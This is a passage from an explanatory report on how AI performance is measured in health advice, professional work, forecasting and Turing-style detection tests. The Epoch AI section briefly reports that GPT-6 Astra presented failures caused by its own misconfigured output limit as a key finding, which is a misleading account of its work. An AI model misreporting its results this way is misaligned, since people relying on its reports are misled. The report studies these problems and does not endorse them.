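| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered ratings by about 0.3 points, while the difference between the texts was about 1.0 points. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the difference between the texts was 0.65 points, or 0.56 standard deviations. The size of the label effect is uncertain because the researchers excluded about 1,000 people who failed checks, including one on whether they remembered the label. In the final sample, twice as many people had seen the physician label as the chatbot label. If people who saw the chatbot label failed the checks more often, the groups may no longer be comparable.

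Patients using a real service would usually know they were dealing with AI. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment with emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once people learned that AI had been involved. ChatGPT's lead over forum physicians is large enough to persist despite this effect, but its lead over therapists who were trying to win may not be.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

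HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces the panel of raters with a rubric and an AI grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. Scoring works as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation and writes the next reply.
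2. The grader, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Good features carry positive points and harmful ones negative points.
3. The score is the total points earned divided by the most points a reply could earn.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 7 points for advising urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age and 3 for plain language, and takes away 8 for recommending aspirin. A plainly written reply that advises urgent care but never asks the baby's age scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 2 out of 15, or 13%.

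OpenAI checked the grader against physicians, but physicians also disagree with each other. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a jury of AI models reached an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians reached 0.43 with each other. The jury's slightly higher agreement may come from combining several judges' scores.

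### HealthBench scores from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

HealthBench has been run on more generations of models than most tests of advice. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-5 in 2025. HealthBench Hard contains the most difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 important criteria that several physicians validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
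| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The gains are large except on Consensus, where even GPT-4o was close to the ceiling. (GPT-4o's zero on Hard doesn't mean that its replies contained nothing useful, because penalties can cancel out credit.)

A model can score higher than another and still make more mistakes. OpenAI also measured how often models made inaccurate statements on HealthBench Hard, and the rate fell from 15.8% for GPT-4o to 1.6% for GPT-5. But o3's rate was higher than o1's (12.9% against 11.1%), even though o3 scored 24 points more on the same conversations.

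Longer replies also have more chances to meet the positive criteria. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore include a correction for length. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench, each additional 500 characters costs 2.99 points, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate. The corrected scores are:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
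|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

Joining the two tables would suggest that health advice got worse after GPT-5. The length correction didn't cause the drop, since GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench score is even lower without it, at 56.9. GPT-5 may have earned more points by writing longer replies. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, its replies would need to have been about 1,700 characters longer than Astra's, or roughly twice as long, to explain the whole gap. That is possible, but a change in the grader or the set-up could also explain it, so the tables need to stay separate.

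The last column is for HealthBench Professional, a newer test. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which a model answers a clinician's question, each with its own physician-written rubric. The test is deliberately hard, and about a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical professionals. That 11-point gain with the same model is almost as large as the 13-point gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

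Scores on the original HealthBench almost stopped rising in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.5 by just 1.8 points. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where flaws in the measurement hide further improvement. The company recommends HealthBench Professional because gains there have better predicted gains on its other tests.

This explanation is plausible, but GPT-5's earlier score of 67.2 suggests that HealthBench still had room for higher scores, unless answer length or a different set-up produced that result. The two tests also cover different uses, so advice to the public could be levelling off while answers to clinicians keep improving.

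In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several generations of models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models.

This is a much fairer comparison than one with forum replies, and including older models makes it useful for tracking progress. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and it improves its models using criteria based on feedback from a network of more than 260 physicians. If the panel came from the same network, the newer models may have partly learned the panel's preferences. *A rubric-based controlled comparison* cites a study in which using rubrics as training rewards raised HealthBench scores.

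High average scores can hide dangerous answers. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

### From good answers to better health

In an Oxford-led experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used chatbots were no better than a control group at identifying medical conditions. A model can do well on a benchmark and still be little help to real users, because the benchmark supplies the patient's side of the conversation. Real users have to mention the relevant symptoms, recognise the right suggestion among several and act on it.

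Suppose a model names the right condition 90% of the time when it has all the relevant facts. If users provide those facts in 60% of conversations and then accept the right suggestion 70% of the time, only about 38% of conversations succeed (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7), assuming the others all fail. Perfect diagnoses would raise this to 42%. If the model instead asked better questions and got the facts in 80% of conversations, the success rate would rise to about 50%. HealthBench can reward a model for asking a good question, but it can't measure whether a real user would answer it.

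Trials can measure outcomes directly. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions fell more among people assigned to Therabot than among those on the waiting list.

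This is better evidence that a chatbot can help people than any rating of its empathy. But the comparison with a waiting list can't show how much of the benefit came from what Therabot wrote, rather than from regular prompts, attention or expecting to get better. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three possible reasons for Therabot's success: it was based on established psychotherapy, it was always available and its conversations were personalised. To find out how much the language model matters, researchers would need to compare Therabot with a scripted chatbot that used the same therapy and was always available.

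The trial also can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, because no group in it saw a therapist. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, but this is another rating and doesn't measure how well the treatment worked.

A randomised trial doesn't necessarily measure patients' outcomes. One such trial in Howcroft and colleagues' review tested a chatbot that worked with nurses at a hospital's reception desk. It added another set of empathy ratings to the review, made by observers who read the transcripts.

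Tracking progress through outcomes would take large trials comparing an old model with a new one. If the new model reduced symptoms by an extra 0.2 standard deviations, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 390 people per model (2 × 2.8² / 0.2²), or about 780 in total, almost four times as many as in the Therabot trial.

### Harm that builds up over many turns

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are spying through the walls. A reply that acknowledges how frightening this must be could deserve high marks for empathy. But if the model treats the spying as real for forty more replies, it may strengthen a delusion, even though many of those replies would seem kind on their own.

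Qualities that raters like may add to this risk. In Ruben and colleagues' study, trained coders found more validation, reassurance and non-judgemental language in ChatGPT's replies than in the physicians'. Such language usually comforts people, but validating someone's fear can turn into agreeing with a false belief. A rater who sees a single reply can't tell whether that is happening.

Tests with a fixed conversation also miss some of these failures, because the model's own earlier replies don't affect how the conversation develops. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests in which a simulated user responds to the model's messages. They cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

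A high share of safe messages can hide a harmful conversation. If one reply in forty encourages self-harm, 97.5% of the messages are safe. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about a third of forty-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. Failures are probably not independent, since a reply that accepts a false belief may lead to others that build on it. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is therefore also worth reporting.

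OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. A simulated user also can't become more or less delusional, so measuring whether conversations worsen delusions requires following real users over time, as the Therabot trial did to measure benefit.

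## Grading strategy and professional judgement

Suppose a model writes a report that advises a company to close a factory. Experts can mark the report the same day. If the report predicts that demand will fall by a tenth next year, sales figures will later show whether it was right. A trial could give such advice to some companies but not others and compare their profits. Researchers mostly have experts mark the work because that is fastest, although the marks reflect what experts think of the advice rather than what happens to people who follow it.

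### Comparing AI work with a professional's

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test models on the work of 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, along with a finished version of each. Other professionals in the same occupation compare that version with a model's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, equally good or worse.

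Scores rose quickly. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Ties count as successes, which inflates the scores. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% scores 60%, although it is level with the professionals. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

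As models win more often, the professional's version becomes a less useful anchor, like the weakest models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that high scores on GDPval haven't come with large effects on the economy. It argues that benchmarks need clean, closed-ended tasks so that researchers can run them often, while real work is messier. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. GDPval tasks specify what to produce, and deciding that is often the part of real work that takes judgement.

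Models do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, including video, design and architecture. Human evaluators again compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good:

| AI agent | Share | Projects out of 240 |
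|---|---|---|
| Best at the index's release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three agents also had better supporting software, so the models alone may not account for the whole rise.

A pass mark like this can hide steady progress for a long time and then exaggerate it. Suppose a client accepts a project only if it meets all 20 requirements, and an agent's success on one requirement doesn't affect its chance of meeting the others. If the agent meets each requirement 80% of the time, the client will accept about 1% of its projects. At 90% the client will accept 12%, and at 95% the client will accept 36%.

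### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

Epoch AI avoids this problem by counting how many requirements a piece of work meets. Its Automation Reports grew out of an experiment in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his tasks to AI. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were wrong. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing system and made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it in response to around forty comments from Ho over two rounds, but it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

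Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October 2026, with 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models attempted the tasks. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

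Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch AI graded the models' work by hand, using a rubric that sets the standard for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, meaning that their work met an average of 65% of the rubric's items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to the model.

Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or send back work of that quality from a person. The score also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier items first. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

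The mistakes they describe are mostly failures of judgement:

- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart crowded with information. A human designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

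In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could help explain the other failings, because a model that can't recognise better work is less likely to revise its own.

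The table compares the leaders' scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index scores come from Mantell and Stewart and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

| Round | Model | Epoch AI's own tasks | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 166 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 169 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | 174 |
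| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |

If the tasks and rubric stayed the same, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's newer model rose on the index without getting better at Epoch AI's work. But the set of tasks can change. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If a model averages 65% on 11 tasks and scores 100% on one of them, removing that task lowers its average to 61.5%. To measure the trend, Epoch AI would need to report scores on the tasks that both rounds share.

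The 17-point gap between the two November models is more reliable because both took part in the same round. If the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. The lead would then be hard to attribute to luck, though another employer might weigh the tasks differently.

A rubric score also leaves out how long it takes to repair the work. A report that meets 80% of the rubric may save an employee most of a day if the rest can be fixed in ten minutes, but the employee has to start again if the rest includes a mistake in the experiment's design. Recording the time an employee needs to bring each piece of work up to standard would help show how much a higher score is worth.

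### Who chooses the tasks

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the two November leaders in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra first on its 206 tasks. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They instead cover fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Choosing fields this way is sensible for deciding between expensive models. But if AI is improving fastest in those fields, the results will overstate its progress in professional work as a whole.

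Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, has separate leaderboards for different kinds of work in its *APEX Benchmarks*. The best score is 75.5% for multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting, and 67.6% for software engineering. Nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets of tasks, so we can't conclude from these scores that AI is better at consulting than at programming.

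Mercor also shows how much scores can depend on familiar tasks. It wrote 100 new tasks in the style of BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. GPT-6 Sol scored 89.4% on the original and 63.2% on Mercor's extended version, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% and 73.0%. The new tasks may be harder, but the change in the models' ranking suggests that some models had adapted to the public test more than others. Tests of professional judgement that use published tasks could have the same problem.

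### METR's hard-to-score tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 report, found that models are improving both on checkable tasks and on tasks that need judgement and are hard to score. On the checkable tasks, most of them in software, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. By this measure, public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

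METR's own staff judged some of those tasks. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs have still improved. A year ago, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful or the two verdicts cover different designs.

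These verdicts support only a ranking, so they can't show how fast models are improving or how far judgement lags behind coding. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to such tasks.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that success on METR's tasks overstates success at ordinary work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks set by the company's own employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside companies with the length extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's internal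 figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

Some of that gap could come from the comparison itself. Naam used extrapolated lengths rather than lengths METR had measured, and four months is too short to establish a trend. Employees may also give models vaguer tasks than METR does, or estimate the human time differently. The slow growth would be harder to attribute to the comparison if it continued for a year with the same kinds of tasks.

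### Letting events settle a prediction

When Ho tried to automate his own tasks, he also predicted when AI would succeed at them. He gave a 10% chance that AI could rebuild the economic model's website on its first try by the end of 2026. The Brier score marks such a prediction by how far the probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AI fails to rebuild the website in time, Ho's score is (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. If it succeeds, the score is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

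Ho's prediction is an imperfect example because he has to decide whether the website is good enough to use. Forecasting tests avoid this judgement by using questions whose answers will appear in public records, such as who will win an election or what next month's inflation rate will be.

Even a perfect forecaster can't average a score of zero on uncertain events. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who says 50% averages 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error in the probability. Scores therefore depend heavily on how predictable the questions are, and a yearly average could improve just because the questions got easier.

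ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adjusts its scores for difficulty. It regularly asks models about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. It also compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. If the superforecasters had known the true probabilities, the 0.02 gap would mean the model's probabilities were typically off by about 14 percentage points.

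The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Scores also lag behind model releases, because a model released in November 2026 can't have a score on year-long questions before November 2027. Early results therefore rely on questions about the next few weeks or months.

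Forecasting and strategy require some of the same skills. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market has to weigh incomplete evidence, look at how similar ventures turned out and admit uncertainty. A model that is confidently wrong about public events will probably also be unreliable about private ones, such as the outcome of a company's new venture.

But a forecaster answers a question that somebody else has written. The manager first has to come up with the idea of entering the new market, and the best strategy may be one that nobody has listed. Strategy also requires predicting what would happen under each choice, and the company sees the outcome only of the choice it makes. A model could therefore forecast as well as superforecasters and still give unimaginative advice.

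Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions either. Suppose entering a market costs £3 million and brings in £10 million if it works, so entering is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%. Improving the forecast from 60% to 70% doesn't change the decision, but improving it from 25% to 35% reverses it. The expected Brier score improves by the same amount in both cases if the second figure is the true probability.

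Choosing which original research idea to try takes judgement, and an experiment can show whether the choice was good without years of waiting. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which a model must invent a new technique for training AI. The researchers then measure how much the technique improves performance and compare it with the gain from a recent human invention that the model has never seen.

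The best attempts achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique, even though the models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version compares the models with a single human paper. Researchers usually write papers about ideas that worked, so the comparison is with a human success rather than a typical human attempt.

### Following people who took the advice

In the best-known trial of AI business advice, from 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp. They tracked the businesses' revenues and profits for about five months.

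On average, the AI mentor made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the mentor, while owners of weaker businesses did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but an exploratory analysis of the conversations suggested that the owners of weaker businesses had asked about harder problems.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can learn little from these figures about the advice that current models give. The split still matters for measurement, because a panel marking the mentor's replies could have judged whether they were sensible but not whether the owner had the money or skill to act on them. As in the health experiments, the result depends on the user as well as the model. If stronger businesses were the first to adopt AI, a study of early users would make the advice look better than it is for businesses in general.

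Repeating such a trial for each generation of models would be expensive because profits vary so much. Suppose that, after adjusting for earlier results, the standard deviation of profits is 60% of the average. Detecting a 5% gain from a newer model, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, would take about 2,260 businesses per model (2 × 2.8² × 0.6² / 0.05²). Testing whether the newer model had stopped harming weaker businesses would take about as many weaker businesses per model if the effect were equally small.

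Researchers could get results sooner by recording whether business owners follow the advice, since that varies less than profits do. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can change people's minds with false claims as well as true ones, so a model that gets more owners to follow its advice may not be giving better advice.

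## Whether people can tell an AI from a person

Researchers can also mix a model's messages with people's and ask judges to tell them apart. The detection rate is how often the judges are right. Unlike most measures of open-ended writing, it has an answer key, because the researchers know who wrote each message.

The idea comes from an imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often treat fooling 30% of judges as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's prediction and was never the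 criterion.

Modern experiments use one of two designs. In a two-party test, the judge has one conversation and says whether the partner was a person or an AI. Researchers usually report the pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges call the partner human. Guessing can produce any pass rate. For example, a trusting judge who can't tell the difference might call 70% of all partners human. Researchers therefore have to compare an AI's pass rate with that of real people in the same test.

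In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and an AI at the same time, then decides which one is the person. Exactly one of them is human, so how trusting the judge is doesn't affect the result, and a judge who guesses at random will choose the AI 50% of the time.

A perfect imitation would score 50% in a three-party test, because the judge could only guess which participant was human. A model that judges pick as the human 73% of the time is not a better imitation than one that scores 50%. The judges are noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, since they would be right 73% of the time if they reversed every verdict.

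### Discrimination and bias

Suppose a judge in a two-party test calls 80% of people and 70% of AIs human. The judge seems good at recognising people but is right about only 30% of the AIs. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Psychologists separate the ability to discriminate from the tendency to answer "human" with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

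d′ = z(share of people called human) − z(share of AIs called human)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who can't tell an AI from a person has a d′ of 0. The judge in the example has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.3.

Suppose this judge reads about chatbots posing as people, grows suspicious, and calls only half of all real people human. If d′ stays the same, the AI's pass rate (the share of AIs the judge calls human) will drop from 70% to about 38%, although neither the AI nor the judge's ability to spot it has changed.

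Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego have run both kinds of test. Their first two-party test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), used volunteers on a public website. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the next, used 500 paid participants. Conversations lasted up to five minutes. Both tests included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognize a weak machine. The last column below is calculated from the published pass rates.

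| Test | AI | AI's pass rate | People's pass rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 1.2 |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 66% | 1.3 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.2 |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.3 |

Jones and Bergen concluded in 2024 that GPT-4 had passed, because judges called it human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. But the judges called real people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they had a slight ability to tell the two apart. Their d′ was about the same as the judge's in the example.

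GPT-3.5's improvement is a reason not to read these pass rates as a trend. It passed in 14% of 28 games with the best prompt from 2023, and in 50% of games a few months later, when the 2024 test used a lightly edited version of that prompt. The pass rates of ELIZA and of real people hardly changed, so the judges hadn't simply become more trusting. The 2024 test also used a newer version of GPT-3.5, included more recent news in the prompt, and had each judge play only once. Some combination of these changes made far more difference than the four points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024.

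### A person and an AI side by side

The three-party test appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal the next year, as Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Students and paid online participants played 1,023 five-minute games on a split screen. Some models had a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were told only to convince the judge that they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. A later round ran for 15 minutes. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human:

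| Model | Length of game | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 minutes | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | – | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 minutes | 56% | – |

Judges picked ELIZA in 23% of the short games and 17% of the long ones. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA among either the students or the online participants.

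Most of the difference between GPT-4o's 21% and GPT-4.5's 73% comes from the prompt rather than from a year's progress. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 14 points, and adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by another 37. GPT-4o with a persona had already passed 77% of the time in a two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite.

The longer games don't show progress from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 either. The researchers couldn't retest GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it, but Llama 3.1 took part in both rounds, so both models can be compared with it. Among online participants, GPT-4.5 led Llama by 11 points in the short games, and GPT-5 led it by 4 points in the long ones. The difference between those leads is small enough to be due to chance.

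The results also depend on who the judges are. In the short games, online participants picked Llama with its persona as the human 65% of the time, while students did so 45% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could use knowledge they shared with the human witnesses, such as the latest slang and lunch spots on campus.

### Finland, and a newer generation of models

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because training data contains much less of it than English. They ran 36 three-party games with GPT-5.2, which wrote its own persona prompt. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average because everyone was also answering someone else's questions. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

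The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two because they were relying on an outdated idea of what a chatbot sounds like.

Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That rule makes it easier for a model to pass in a small study. With 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The study also didn't include a weak chatbot like ELIZA to check whether these judges could recognize any chatbot.

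*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of progress between generations. It measured d′ directly, using more than 3,800 human judges. People and models wrote short answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Each judge saw a person's answer beside a model's and had to pick out either the AI's answer or the person's.

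| Task | d′ against GPT-4 | d′ against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Find the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Judges found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4, perhaps partly because its answers were closer in length to people's. Judges had relied heavily on length to spot GPT-4.

A three-party score near 50% could mean that the answers were alike or that the judges missed the differences. Zhao and colleagues also investigated which explanation was right. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos, punctuation and length distinguished people's answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5 had a d′ of about 2 when it acted as the judge. So the differences had shrunk, but there were still plenty that most people didn't notice.

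### Readers who use AI for writing

Some people do notice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them from American publications and half by AI on the same topics. Five of the nine often used language models for writing or editing. The other four used them rarely, or not for writing. On 60 articles, with GPT-4o as the AI, the results were:

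| Readers | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 92.7% | about 4% | 4.39 |
| Others | 56.7% | about 52% | 4.03 |

The less experienced readers caught more than half of the AI articles, but only because they judged about half of all the articles to be AI-written. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell AI articles from human ones, was roughly 0.1, compared with more than 3 for the frequent users. They still felt almost as confident as the frequent users did.

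The five frequent users then read 240 more articles, including some by other models and some that an AI had reworded to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. Nine readers is a small sample, but the frequent users weren't simply the top scorers from a large group. One stood out in a pilot, and the researchers then recruited four others with a similar background, all of whom did well.

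The group did better than some of its members. One reader, who had caught at least 87% of AI articles in each of the first three rounds, caught 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none when the model had instructions for sounding human. This reader mistook contractions and slang for signs of a human writer, as the Finnish judges did.

Knowing the subject seems to help people identify AI writing less than being familiar with AI prose does. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of detection studies, describes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Readers in the Villanova study, who were judging fiction, also did little better than chance, if at all.

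It is less clear that experience helps people spot an AI in conversation. In Jones and Bergen's tests from 2024 and 2026, people who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them. This may be because people learn less about a chatbot's prose by using it than by editing its output. Judges in the tests also had less evidence, since the models were pretending to be people and each message in the three-party test was limited to 300 characters. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, but they suggest doing so to see whether anyone can reliably catch the models.

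AI models have become good detectors too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had 72 models judge 860 documents. GPT-4o identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Current AI prose therefore still has distinctive features, even if most readers can't identify them.

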